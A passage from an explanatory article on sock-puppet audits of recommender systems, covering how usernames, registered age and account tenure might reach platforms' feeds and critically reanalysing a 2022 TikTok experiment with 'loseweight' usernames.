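# Sock-puppet audits of recommender systems: do usernames and account age change what a platform shows?

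## What is a sock-puppet audit of a recommender system?

A sock-puppet audit is an experiment in which researchers study an online platform using fake accounts that pose as ordinary users. Each account, called a sock puppet, behaves according to fixed rules, and the researchers record what the platform shows it. These audits usually study the recommender, the system that chooses and orders the items each user sees, such as the videos in TikTok's For You feed or the grid on YouTube's homepage.

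Before the owner of a new account has watched anything, the platform already has a username, a date of birth and the time the account was created. Any or none of these might change what the owner sees. Because of how recommenders work, people outside the company mostly have to find out by experiment.

### How a recommender chooses

The platforms' descriptions differ in detail but follow much the same sequence, which starts with gathering candidates. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced this step through code that X (formerly Twitter) has published, and put the number of posts gathered at about 1,700 each time a user opens the For You timeline. Some of these come from accounts the user follows, and the rest are posts from other accounts that the system finds using models of the user's interests and interactions.

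A model then estimates how likely the user is to take actions such as liking, sharing, finishing or skipping each candidate. TikTok combines these estimates into one score per video. The documentation for X's 2026 code release gives a formula that multiplies the probability of each action by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are positive for likes and shares and negative for blocks and reports. Suppose the weights are 1 for a like, 2 for watching to the end and −20 for a report. A video with a 10% chance of a like, a 50% chance of a full viewing and a 1% chance of a report scores 0.1 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.9. Another video with a 30% chance of a like, a 20% chance of a full viewing and no chance of a report scores 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so it appears lower down even though the user is three times as likely to like it.

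Platforms then rank items by score and apply further rules to the result. TikTok, for instance, replaces videos that are too similar to those next to them in the feed, and it does not recommend anything made by a user under 16.

Finally the user reacts, and the reaction becomes material for the next prediction. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, explains why platforms lean so heavily on engagement: a company may care about revenue or about keeping its users happy, but only engagement gives it feedback on every single post. The feedback need not be deliberate. YouTube lists watch history among its main signals, beside likes, searches and subscriptions, and Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, describe a TikTok feed that draws inferences from how long a user stays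 on a video. A false account therefore cannot just sit and look. Scrolling past is behaviour too, and an account that never presses a button still shapes its own feed. (An account opened a minute ago has supplied no such data yet, which leaves the recommender with what engineers call the cold-start problem.)

### Why outsiders cannot simply read the rules

Most platforms keep their code secret, partly to protect it from competitors and partly to stop spammers from gaming it. Even if they published it, the code might not reveal much. In *Auditing Algorithms*, an early and influential paper on research designs for auditing platforms, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) warned that nobody should expect to find a line of code that amounts to "if the user is not white, discriminate". A program's output depends on its data, and when there are many variables, it is close to impossible to predict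 the output without putting in actual values.

X is a good test of that warning, since it was the first very large platform to publish its recommender in such detail. Bekavac and Mayer examined the 2025 version, roughly 615,000 lines, and found 13 places where running code depends on something the release leaves out. The missing parts include the ranking model and the real values of 30 scoring weights, which are all set to zero in the public version. A reader can learn that X predicts replies, but not how much weight it gives them. The 2026 release includes a small trained model that anyone can run. But X also states there that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and now relies on a neural network to learn relevance from users' engagement histories. If a username affected recommendations in such a system, there might be no explicit rule for it in the code.

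European law may give researchers somewhat more access to recommender systems. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe their main recommender parameters in plain language, and the largest platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give vetted researchers access to non-public data. The Act does not mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in it that would exclude code. For now, most audits treat the recommender as a black box, which means that researchers choose its inputs and observe its outputs. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) attributes this to legal limits and platforms' lack of cooperation.

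### The three steps

An audit starts with a question, which determines the user profiles and actions to simulate, as *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, explains. The researchers then create accounts, choosing a name, a birth date and any other details the platform asks of a new user. Creating accounts can be the expensive part. *How Audit Methodologies Can Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2023) describes puzzles that screen out software, blocks on automated sign-ups, and demands for a verified phone number for each account.

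The second step is to give each account some behaviour. In place of a person's tastes, each sock puppet has a script, a fixed set of rules for how it watches, skips, likes, follows or searches. Scripts vary a good deal. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) had each puppet watch 40 videos on one assigned topic, for up to half an hour per video. A control group then only reloaded the homepage. In *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media*, Lahsaini, Lechiakh and Maurer (2024) gave four accounts histories of 70 to 130 videos each, on themes such as medicine or conspiracy theories, and left two more with no history.

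Then the researchers record what the platform recommends. They have to choose where to collect recommendations, because these appear in several places. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube from machines in Kyrgyzstan, collected them from the homepage, search results, autoplay queue and sidebar. Its puppets were automated web browsers, and each was used only once. Reusing one would have risked carry-over, which happens when an earlier session or another account influences a feed.

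### What the other kinds of audit leave open

Sandvig and colleagues listed the sock-puppet audit as one of five audit designs. In a code audit, researchers read the program. In a user survey, they ask people what a platform has shown them, or collect people's own records of it. In a scraping audit, they send the platform repeated requests and save what comes back, and in a crowdsourced audit, they recruit real people to do the testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) adds a sixth design, in which auditors query the platform through an interface it provides for programmers.

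In a sock-puppet audit, software operates the accounts, so researchers can change one trait, such as the username or birth date, and hold constant everything else within their control. Isolating the effect of such a trait requires this degree of control, which only sock puppets offer. If a survey finds that teenagers report more dieting videos than adults do, the cause could be the birth date on the account, the teenagers' viewing habits, their friends, or their memories of what they saw. The survey cannot separate these explanations because nobody assigned the ages at random. Scraping has the same weakness, and a scraper does not act like a user. Crowdsourcing comes closer because recruits can follow instructions and even play a part, but they still have different phones and personal histories.

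The idea is older than social media. In a classic test for discrimination, which Sandvig and colleagues take as their model, researchers send employers equivalent résumés, some from an "Emily" and some from a "Lakisha", randomly choose which employer gets which, and compare the replies. A username audit does nearly the same thing with a recommender instead of an employer. But an employer reads the name once and decides, whereas a recommender keeps adjusting to everything the account does afterwards, so any effect of the name has to show up in a feed that is also changing for other reasons.

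Sock puppets give researchers more control than studies of real users, but less realism. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls them "at best a proxy" for individual users. Even a sound experiment with test accounts may lack ecological validity, meaning that its results may not hold for real people using the platform normally. Liu and colleagues openly accepted this trade-off. An earlier field study of YouTube's feedback buttons used real volunteers and was more realistic than a puppet study could be, but the volunteers were free to watch and click other things during the study, which made it harder to isolate the effect of any one button. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) makes the related point that automated accounts reveal a recommender's baseline, which real users' activity would obscure.

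Sandvig and colleagues preferred crowdsourcing to sock puppets, largely because they feared that researchers who ran scripts would break American computer-misuse law, but researchers have since used sock puppets widely.

### Two kinds of name and two kinds of age

On most platforms, an account has a username and a display name. The username is a unique handle that identifies the account and is often part of the profile's web address. The display name appears at the top of the profile. Many accounts can share the same display name, and the owner can usually change it freely. If auditors change both names at once, they can't tell which one affected what the platform showed.

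"Age" is more ambiguous, because people use it for two unrelated quantities. Registered age is the user's age according to the birth date given at sign-up. Account tenure is the time since the account was created, regardless of activity. A 17-year-old may have an older account than a 40-year-old. Platforms openly act on registered age. TikTok, for example, withholds overtly mature content from accounts with a registered age of 13 to 17.

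A platform may not rely only on the age a puppet declares. According to YouTube's *Kids & Teens* page, the company supplements the declared age on American accounts with a model that estimates whether the user is over or under 18. The model's signals include the kinds of videos the user searches for, the categories the user has watched, and "the longevity of the account". YouTube applies the model regardless of the registered birth date, in Britain, the EU and several other places as well as the United States, and adjusts recommendations for anyone it judges to be a minor. So if researchers register a puppet as a 30-year-old and have it watch cartoons on a day-old account, YouTube might well treat it as a teenager, and the researchers would be comparing declared ages that differ from the ages YouTube uses.

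Auditors also need to separate tenure from account history, the record of what the account has watched, liked, followed and searched for. An old account normally has a long history, so comparing a well-used account with a new one mixes the effects of the two. To isolate tenure, someone would have to open an account and leave it idle for months.

### Two accounts and a twin

A researcher who wants to know whether a username affects a video feed might open two accounts on the same morning, in the same city, on two phones of the same model, with the same birth date and language. One account would have the username "knitting_nora" and the other "nora_5518". The researcher would follow the same script on both, watching every cooking video to the end, leaving every other video after two seconds, and stopping after 200 videos. As far as the researcher could arrange it, the accounts would differ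 only in username. A serious version would use many accounts with each type of username. Each group of accounts given the same value of the trait being tested is called an arm.

A confound is anything other than the factor being tested that differs between the arms and could by itself produce a difference in the feeds. If all the knitting accounts ran on iPhones and all the plain ones on Android, the phones might explain the result. This is a realistic worry because TikTok and Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* page both list the device's operating system as a signal. Timing can also be a confound because new videos arrive constantly, so Chandio and colleagues kept paired puppets within a few seconds of each other. Researchers can hold such things equal, or toss a coin to decide which phone gets which name so that differences between phones do not line up systematically with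 the names.

Even then the two feeds will not match. A recommender may happen to show "knitting_nora" three cooking videos early on. The script watches all three, the recommender shows more, and the two accounts end up with different histories even though both followed the same rules. Platforms also add variation. X's code allows for random noise in the ranking, and for settings that differ between groups of users in the company's experiments. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) concludes that nobody can run exactly the same experiment on a recommender twice, because past actions always affect what it recommends.

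A twin control is a second account set up and run identically at the same time, to measure how much feeds differ by chance. Suppose the feeds of "knitting_nora" and "nora_5518" have 60 of their 200 videos in common. If "nora_5518" and its twin share only 62, chance could explain nearly all of the difference between the first two feeds. If the twins shared 150, the effect of the name would be worth investigating. One pair of twins is weak evidence, so Chandio and colleagues ran at least eight identical, synchronised crawls for each setting they tested, which also reduced the influence of the platform's own experiments.

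Twin accounts can't have identical usernames because a platform gives each username to only one account. The twin of "nora_5518" might be called "nora_5581", and the researcher has to assume that the recommender treats the two strings alike. Display names and birth dates can match exactly, since any number of accounts can share them.

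## How could a username or an account's age reach the recommender?

The usernames "knitting_nora" and "nora_5518" can lead to different feeds only if the username reaches the recommender or something the recommender depends on. The same is true of a birth date and an account's creation date. A platform could feed profile details directly into its model, process the username as text, apply rules based on registered age, or trust new accounts less than established ones. Other users could also react to the name, and their reactions could affect what the recommender shows. Company documents confirm some of these routes, but the rest are guesses.

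### What the platforms say they use

TikTok first explained its recommendation signals in 2020, and Tech Brew (2020), a business newsletter, sorted them by strength. Watching a video to the end, sharing it and following its creator were strong signals, while the device, the language setting and whether viewer and creator live in the same country were weak ones. A later list from TikTok (2023) is similar, and both lists include the interests that a new user picks at sign-up. Neither list includes the viewer's username or the account's age.

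*Teaching Gemini to Speak YouTube* (Tandon, 2025), a talk about rebuilding YouTube's recommender on Google's Gemini language model, named age, gender, location, the last hundred videos watched, comments and subscriptions as inputs. For Instagram, *You See It, They Don't* (Nutakki, Kempermann and Weber, 2026) summarises Meta's account of how it ranks comments. The inputs it mentions are predicted actions, such as the chance that a user will report a comment, reply to it or scroll past it. X lists engagement history, follows, chosen topics, IP address and a map of mutual follows. The username its system fetches for each post is the author's, not the viewer's.

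None of these descriptions includes the viewer's username, though for Instagram this applies only to comments. YouTube does, however, use account age to estimate whether a user is a minor, and X's code treats new users differently in at least two places.

A signal's absence from a list is weak evidence that a platform ignores it. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose only the "main" parameters, and ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, notes that the auditors who check compliance disagree about what counts as main. ISD also cites researchers who caught TikTok giving false explanations. An account that had never commented was shown the explanation "You commented on similar videos." Published code also goes out of date. In August 2026 X released a codebase 10 to 15 times larger than before, with the weights for its signals, according to a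 TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Most of the analysis below relies on the May release, whose details may have changed.

### Profile fields at cold start

A recommender has to fill the first screen even when it has no viewing history for a user. It can start with what people with similar profiles tend to watch. Statisticians call this starting estimate a prior because it comes before any data from the user's own viewing history.

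YouTube has used profile fields in this way for at least a decade. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin) describes the 2016 system, which fed the user's gender and age (not the account's age) directly into a neural network as numbers between 0 and 1, alongside learned representations of region and device. These inputs were meant to make recommendations "behave reasonably for new users".

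YouTube has since replaced much of that system. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that was already helping to choose candidate videos in production. Its input includes up to roughly 100 recent watches, a set of user features, and details of the video now playing. A day-old sock puppet has few watches, so its user features presumably count for more than a regular viewer's. The paper does not list these features, but Tandon's talk gives an example that uses demographics. For an American Android user watching Olympics highlights, the older system suggested more men's track races, while the new model used the user's demographics and watch history to suggest women's races. Tandon added that the model was especially useful for users the system has less information about, though he gave no figures.

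Outside YouTube, Boya Xu, a marketing researcher interviewed in Data Skeptic's *Cracking the Cold Start Problem*, also uses demographic information as a prior to learn about new users faster.

A field can be an input to the recommender without having much effect. Nutakki and colleagues set the gender field to female on two new Instagram accounts and to male on two others. Within each pair, one account followed Democratic politicians and the other followed Republican ones. They then compared the top ten comments that each account saw on the same 200 posts, from two locations. On average, only 12% of comments differed between any two collections, and gender shifted that figure by no more than a few percentage points. The study had only one account for each combination of gender and politics, so even this small effect may not be robust. The result also concerns comments, which may be less personalised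 than a video feed.

### How behaviour outweighs a first guess

Suppose a recommender estimates how likely a user is to finish a fitness video, and gives its prior the same weight as 20 videos of real evidence. For an account named "gym_greta" the prior is 30%, as if the account had already finished 6 fitness videos out of 20. For "greta_4471" it is 20%, or 4 out of 20. Once an account has seen *n* real fitness videos and finished *k* of them, the estimate becomes

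(20 × prior + *k*) / (20 + *n*).

If both accounts then see 20 fitness videos and finish 5, the estimates become 11/40 and 9/40, or 27.5% and 22.5%, and the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 5. After 180 videos, with 45 finished, the estimates are 51/200 and 49/200, and the gap is 1 point. After *n* videos, the gap is 10 × 20 / (20 + *n*) points. The weight of 20 is invented, but the effect of any prior with a fixed weight fades in this way. An audit that discarded the first hundred videos as a warm-up period would therefore miss most of the effect.

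The calculation assumes that both accounts supply the same evidence. In a live feed they may not, because the recommender's estimate affects what each account watches. In an extreme case, known as a Pólya urn, the recommender shows fitness videos in proportion to their share of everything the account has finished, counting the prior as 20 finished videos. The script finishes every video that appears, so each fitness video makes another one more likely. Accounts that start at 30% and 20% then stay 10 points apart on average, however long they run.

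Chance differences also grow in the same system. If two twin accounts both start at 30%, the standard deviation of the difference between them is 10 percentage points after 20 videos and about 13 after 180. A single pair of accounts could easily show a gap of that size even if the name had no effect, and chance could also completely hide a real effect. Real feeds probably fall between these two models, since a recommender also learns from videos that users skip.

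### The username as text

The most direct way for a username to reach the recommender would be through a language model's prompt. This would be technically easy, since recommenders built on language models already mix text with other data. *PushDualGen* (2026), a system that picks videos for push notifications and writes the accompanying text, takes in "the user profile" along with the user's history, but its description doesn't specify whether the profile contains a name.

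YouTube's model certainly processes some names as text. The training data described by He and colleagues includes the channel's name after each video in a user's watch history, but the paper doesn't describe adding the viewer's own name. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), a language model writes descriptions of a person's interests from a prompt that contains only information about the videos the person has watched, not their username.

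On X, the ranking model has no obvious place for the text of a username. In the design that X (2026) published in January, the model receives a user's engagement history and hashes of the account's ID. A hash here is a calculation that turns the ID into a position in a table of learned numbers, so it doesn't use the letters in the username. Hashing usually sends many IDs to the same positions, and a new account may therefore start with numbers that the model learned from other users. If so, two otherwise identical test accounts could receive different first screens simply because X gave them different IDs.

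A name could also affect recommendations if the platform uses it to guess who the user is. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, trained models to infer gender from the characters in a name, partly with recommender systems in mind, because many internet companies no longer require new users to state their gender. A patent application, *Inferring Gender For Members Of A Social Network Service*, describes looking up a member's name and location in a database that returns a gender and a confidence score, though the application doesn't show that any platform does this.

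X comes closest to a documented case. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, the developer Mehmet Aras reports that the May 2026 code includes a step that attaches a guess at the user's gender, with a confidence score, to the feed request. The step isn't always active, and the released code doesn't show what the guess is based on or how the live system uses it, so it is conjecture that a name affects the guess or that the guess affects the feed. The guesses can also be wrong. In *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms*, Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues surveyed 1,523 people and found that X misclassified women and LGBTQ+ users disproportionately often.

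Guessing gender from usernames would do little to distinguish the two knitting accounts, because both contain "nora", but it would distinguish "nora_5518" from "noah_5518". To test whether a platform picks up a subject from a username, auditors therefore need names that differ in subject but not in apparent gender, and the reverse to test whether it picks up gender.

A safety filter could also process usernames. A platform might check them for terms associated with eating disorders and withhold dieting videos from the accounts it flags. None of the platform documents discussed above describes such a filter. If one exists, a username about weight loss would bring fewer dieting videos, whereas an interest signal would bring more.

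Nutakki and colleagues gave their Instagram accounts gibberish usernames "to avoid any username-specific inference by the platform". The precaution was sensible, but it isn't evidence that Instagram makes such inferences.

### Registered age and inferred age

Registered age has the best-documented route, because platforms announce the rules that depend on it and the law requires some of them. TikTok, for example, limits mature content for teenagers. In the EU, Article 28(2) of the Digital Services Act forbids platforms to show advertisements based on profiling to users they are "aware with reasonable certainty" are minors, defined in the European Commission's guidelines as anyone under 18. *The DSA's Blind Spot* found that TikTok appeared to comply for formal advertisements, but that other commercial videos still followed minors' interests.

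Rules may also change how quickly a feed adapts. Better Internet for Kids, an EU site on young people's safety online, advises that recommenders should collect limited data about minors and avoid relying too much on passive feedback such as viewing time. If a platform followed this advice, a script that only watches and skips would shape the feed of an account registered to a 15-year-old more slowly than one registered to a 30-year-old. An auditor might then conclude that the platform was withholding a topic from the teenager when it was only giving less weight to the puppet's behaviour.

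These rules depend on the age the platform assigns to a user. YouTube's age-estimation model counts an account's longevity among its signals, so longevity has a documented way to affect recommendations. YouTube doesn't explain how it uses longevity, but presumably the signal helps because an account that has existed for 15 years is unlikely to belong to a 12-year-old. Longevity would matter here only if it moved the estimate across 18, so a few more years should make no difference for an account that YouTube would judge to be an adult's anyway.

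### Tenure as a sign of trust

Spammers open accounts in bulk, so platforms have good reason to be wary of new ones. But spam controls mostly concern what an account posts, and a recommender audit measures what the platform shows it. *For You Algorithm Deep Dive* (2026), an independent guide to X's May release, describes a spam classifier that is stricter with accounts that are new or have few followers. This classifier has nothing to assess if a sock puppet never posts.

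The guide also describes a rule that does affect what new users see. X multiplies the score of any post from an account the user doesn't follow by a factor below 1. New users get a higher factor, so that they can discover posts before they have followed many people. Suppose a stranger's post scores 0.8 and a followed account's post scores 0.7. With a factor of 0.8, the stranger's post drops to 0.64 and appears second. With a factor of 0.9, it scores 0.72 and appears first. (The numbers are made up.)

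However, the rule would make no difference for many sock puppets. If a puppet follows nobody, every candidate post comes from a stranger, so X multiplies every score by the same factor and the order stays the same. An audit of X that used only such accounts could therefore find no effect of account age, even though X's code uses it.

Account age also affects the gender guess that Aras found. When the step runs, a new account without a saved guess gets a fresh one, while an older account gets only whatever guess X has already saved. The code uses a cutoff to decide which accounts are new, so any effect should appear as a jump at the cutoff rather than a gradual change.

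Platforms may show worse or blander recommendations to accounts they suspect of being bots, but this is conjecture. X now offers a partial check by letting users download a file that shows whether the company has labeled their account or posts. According to a report on Slashdot, only users who have posted at least 10 times in the past month can use the tool, which rules out most sock puppets.

### Other people's reactions

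Usernames are public, so people can respond to them even if no software does. A knitter who sees "knitting_nora" in a list of suggested accounts might follow it, but would have less reason to follow "nora_5518". How often this happens to a silent, new account is unknown.

What happens afterwards is better documented, at least for X. The system loads a map of the user's mutual follows with each request for a feed, and the *Deep Dive* guide also lists a score for each candidate post that measures overlap in mutual follows. If the script followed knitters back, their connections could start to influence the recommendations. The username would then have caused the change even though the recommender never processed it. A script that never follows anyone back would close off most of this route. (A name can also leak in through a shared device or browser, which is a form of carry-over.)

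### What each route predicts

Each explanation implies a different pattern, which an auditor can look for without seeing any code. The table includes chance differences that the account's own behaviour then amplifies, because an auditor must be able to distinguish any effect of a username or account age from these.

| Explanation | When the difference should appear | What it should look like |
|---|---|---|
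| The recommender takes an interest from the username | In the first videos, before the account has done anything | More videos on the name's own subject, usually fading as history builds up |
| The platform guesses gender from the name | In the first videos | Content associated with the guessed gender, and no difference between names that suggest the same gender |
| A safety filter flags the username | In the first videos, and for as long as the flag remains | Fewer videos on the name's subject |
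| Registered age is an input to the model | In the first videos | Gradual differences across ages, including between adults of 25 and 55, which shrink with use |
| A rule depends on registered or inferred age | At once, and lasting | A sharp break at a threshold such as 18 |
| The platform treats new accounts differently | Until the account passes a cutoff | On X, more posts from strangers, provided that the account follows someone |
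| Other users react to the name | Only after people have noticed the account | Content linked to the people who reacted |
| Behaviour amplifies chance | Near zero at first, then growing | Any direction, with gaps just as large between twins |

The first screen, collected before the script has watched or skipped any video, is the most useful evidence about a username because the account's behaviour cannot yet have influenced it. One pair of accounts is still weak evidence, since results vary randomly and X's hashed IDs may give the two accounts different starting points. Across many pairs, if the recommender infers an interest from the name, the knitting accounts should usually get more knitting videos than their plain counterparts. If the differences are due only to chance, the plain accounts should get more about as often as the knitting accounts do.

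## What happened when TikTok accounts were named "loseweight"?

*Deadly by Design* (2022), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, appears to be the only audit that compared usernames directly. The Center, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and misinformation, opened eight TikTok accounts, four with ordinary female names and four with names containing "loseweight", and counted the videos that TikTok recommended to each group. The "loseweight" accounts received three times as many videos that the Center classed as harmful, and 12 times as many about self-harm and suicide. The experiment was too small, and the Center published too little of its data, to show that the names caused the difference.

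### Eight accounts for half an hour each

The researchers opened two accounts in each of the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. All eight had a registered age of 13, the youngest TikTok allows. In each country, one account had a female name from a random name generator, and the other had one that included "loseweight". According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's press release, *TikTok bombards teens with self harm and eating disorder content*, the "loseweight" usernames also contained a female name. Without one, the two groups of accounts might also have differed in the gender their names suggested.

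The researchers set up each account with a new email address, a cleared phone cache and a fresh installation of TikTok, which should have reduced carry-over between accounts. To make the phones appear to be in the right countries, they changed the language settings, used a VPN and overrode the GPS location. They then checked that the feeds showed local videos.

Researchers operated the accounts by hand in 30-minute sessions, following a script and recording the phone's screen throughout. When a video about body image, mental health or eating disorders appeared in the For You feed, they watched it for 10 seconds and liked it. They scrolled past anything else immediately.

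Afterwards the researchers found 595 relevant videos in the recordings and sorted them into four categories. "Body image" covered weight loss, diets, cosmetic surgery and beauty products. "Mental health" covered anxieties, insecurities and mental health conditions. The other two categories were for videos explicitly about eating disorders and videos about self-harm or suicide.

### Why that name

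The Center called the "loseweight" accounts "vulnerable" because, it said, people with eating disorders often choose usernames that refer to their disorder. It cited a study of Instagram by Reset, a group that campaigns for technology reform. The American edition of that study, Fairplay's *Designing for Disorder* (2022), only weakly supports this claim. Its researchers started with 153 popular accounts that promoted eating disorders or extreme weight loss. Each account had to meet two of three criteria, one of which was that its biography, username, posts or comments contained the community's vocabulary, such as "ana" for anorexia. Usernames therefore helped the researchers choose accounts, but the study didn't measure how many people with eating disorders have such usernames.

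"Loseweight" isn't among the study's examples of this vocabulary, either. It is an ordinary phrase that a dieting adult might pick.

The Center's only other evidence was the case of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old whose death a coroner linked to social media. She had opened a second Twitter account under a handle that seems to express despair.

Researchers can use these accounts to test whether TikTok reacts to "loseweight" in a username. But a reaction wouldn't show how TikTok treats teenagers with eating disorders, most of whom may have quite different usernames.

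### Where "12 times" and "3 times" come from

The Center published these totals, each covering four accounts and two hours of viewing. The ratios in the last column follow from them.

| Category | Ordinary names | "Loseweight" names | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 6 | 74 | 12.3 |
| Eating disorders | 29 | 35 | 1.2 |
| Mental health | 98 | 249 | 2.5 |
| Body image | 87 | 17 | 0.2 |
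| All four categories | 220 | 375 | 1.7 |

The "12 times" figure compares the 74 self-harm and suicide videos shown to the "loseweight" accounts with the 6 shown to the ordinary accounts. Six more for the ordinary accounts would have halved the ratio. The "3 times" figure also counts eating-disorder videos, the other category that the Center calls harmful, which brings the totals to 109 and 35. Self-harm and suicide videos make up 92% of the gap between those totals, so the two headlines are largely based on the same finding.

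A third headline figure, "every 39 seconds", is how often the ordinary accounts received videos about mental health or body image, and it has nothing to do with the names. The press release states that TikTok served "harmful content" that often, but by the report's own definition of harmful, the ordinary accounts received such a video every 206 seconds.

The "3 times" figure also changed meaning in the press. The Guardian's *TikTok self-harm study results 'every parent's nightmare'* (2022) applied it to videos about body image, mental health and eating disorders, but the totals for those categories are 214 and 301, a ratio of 1.4.

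The report's text gives 39 videos about suicide and 38 about self-harm in the "loseweight" feeds, a total of 77, but its table gives 74. Perhaps a few videos were about both.

The totals understate the gap in one respect. Every relevant video took up 10 seconds, so accounts that received many of them had less time to see others. The Center doesn't report how many videos each account saw in total. If the researchers took 3 seconds to recognise and skip an irrelevant video, which is a guess, the ordinary accounts saw about 1,890 videos and the "loseweight" accounts about 1,530. The relevant share would then be 12% for the ordinary accounts and 25% for the "loseweight" accounts, a ratio of 2.1 instead of 1.7.

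### A strange pattern for a name about weight

The number of body-image videos fell from 87 to 17. The Center put all videos about losing weight in that category unless they were explicitly about eating disorders, and eating-disorder videos rose by only six. Nearly all of the increase was in videos about mental health and self-harm, neither of which is mentioned in the username. If TikTok had inferred an interest in losing weight from the username, we would expect it to show more videos about losing weight.

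A safety filter that flagged the name and withheld diet videos could explain part of this. But a filter meant to protect a teenager at risk of an eating disorder should hold back eating-disorder videos before it holds back videos about beauty products, and it would be unlikely to let through 74 videos about self-harm and suicide.

The explanation most favourable to the Center is that TikTok recommends what similar users watch. If accounts with weight-loss names often belong to distressed teenagers who mostly watch videos about depression and self-harm, a recommender that had learned this could show "loseweight" accounts those videos instead of videos about dieting. The idea has only slight support. One of the biographies that Fairplay reproduced from Instagram's eating-disorder community also mentions self-harm. But eating disorders are what that community has in common, so videos about them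 should have increased by much more than a fifth if this explanation were right.

The fall in body-image videos is in some ways better evidence of a name effect than the rise in self-harm videos. The four "loseweight" accounts received 17 body-image videos in total, so each received fewer than the ordinary accounts' average of almost 22. But one unusual feed could have produced that average. If one ordinary account received 75 body-image videos and the other three received four each, then most ordinary accounts were close to the "loseweight" average of just over four.

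### How the script could widen the gap

Mental-health videos rose from 6% of what TikTok showed the "loseweight" accounts in the first ten minutes to 27% in the last ten. The username stayed the same, but between those two periods the researchers liked every mental-health video that appeared.

This growth doesn't rule out an effect of the name. A username might make a small difference to a feed at the start, and the likes might then amplify it. But chance could produce the same initial difference, as it can between twin accounts. The script treated videos about dieting and depression as equally interesting, so one feed could drift towards dieting and another towards depression even if their names had no effect.

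The Center doesn't report what each account saw before its first like, which would help separate these explanations. It also doesn't give percentages for the ordinary accounts to compare with the 6% and 27%. If the ordinary accounts also started at about 6%, the names had little effect on the amount of mental-health content in the first ten minutes, but if they started at 2%, the names might have mattered from the beginning.

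Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, show how much behaviour can change a TikTok feed. They ran 30 new accounts for a week in January 2026. On the first day each account searched for phrases about depression, loneliness or mental health, and every day it scrolled through 40 videos. Ten accounts watched mental-health videos for 25 seconds longer than other videos, another ten did the opposite, and the last ten watched every video for about 7 seconds. None of the 30 accounts liked or followed anything.

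TikTok showed all the accounts similar amounts of mental-health content on the first day. Over the week, mental-health videos made up about 45% of the feeds of accounts that lingered on them, 11–13% for accounts that avoided them and 16–20% for accounts that treated all videos alike. A rise from 6% to 27% is well within what viewing habits can produce, although the Center's accounts had only half an hour and didn't search for anything first.

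The same experiment also suggests how a small early difference could change the kind of mental-health video an account receives. Among the accounts that lingered on such videos, some had begun with searches like "I feel depressed and lonely" and others with searches like "depression help". Both groups received about the same amount of mental-health content, but those that began with expressions of distress received more potentially harmful videos than supportive ones, while those that began with searches for help received more supportive ones. On TikTok in 2022, a username might have had a similar effect, as might liking two or three bleak videos that happened to appear in the first minutes.

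Something of this kind must have happened in at least one of the Center's feeds, because self-harm videos increased much more than mental-health videos in general. The ordinary accounts saw one self-harm video for every 16 mental-health videos. At that rate, the "loseweight" accounts would have seen about 15, but they saw 74. The Center also mentions that one of these accounts received three videos about suicide plans within a minute, which suggests that the videos came in clusters. A few clusters in one account could supply a large part of the total.

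### What the totals hide

The Center published counts for each group of four accounts but not for each account, and its graphs also show group averages. The same totals could come from very different sets of feeds, as in these invented counts of self-harm and suicide videos.

| Country | Spread evenly: "loseweight" | Spread evenly: ordinary | One extreme feed: "loseweight" | One extreme feed: ordinary |
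|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19 | 2 | 70 | 2 |
| Britain | 19 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Canada | 18 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Australia | 18 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 74 | 6 | 74 | 6 |

The headline "12 times" could come from two different patterns. The "loseweight" account may have seen far more of these videos in every country, or one American account may have had an extreme result while the other three pairs showed little or no difference.

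A sign-flip test, a kind of permutation test for matched pairs, starts with the "loseweight" account's count minus the ordinary account's count in each country. In the even version, these differences are 17, 18, 16 and 17, which add up to 68. If the name has no effect, the two accounts in a pair are interchangeable, and each difference could just as easily have been negative. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 equally likely combinations of signs. Only two of them, all positive and all negative, give a total at least as far from zero as 68. The two-sided p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction if names don't matter, is therefore 2/16, or 0.125.

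With four pairs, this test cannot give a p-value below 0.125, however large the differences are. Researchers conventionally ask for a p-value below 0.05, which would take at least six pairs. In the version with one extreme feed, the differences are 68, 1, 1 and −2. Ten of the 16 combinations give a total at least as far from zero as the observed 68, so the p-value is 0.625 and the experiment provides essentially no evidence about names.

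The names varied between accounts, so the sample size is eight accounts, not 80 self-harm and suicide videos. If each video were an independent coin toss, a split of 74 to 6 would have a probability of less than one in a quadrillion. That calculation overstates the evidence, because a researcher who likes one video makes the next more likely, and 70 videos in a single feed may all follow from the same early accident.

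The sign-flip test also assumes that names were assigned at random within each pair, or at least that the two accounts differed only in name. The Center doesn't describe any random assignment or say whether the paired accounts ran at the same time or on the same phone. It also had no twin controls, such as a second ordinary account in each country.

The Center recorded all eight sessions, so it could still answer some of these questions. Anyone with the recordings could count the videos for each account, and separately count those that came before the first like.

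### Who decided what was relevant

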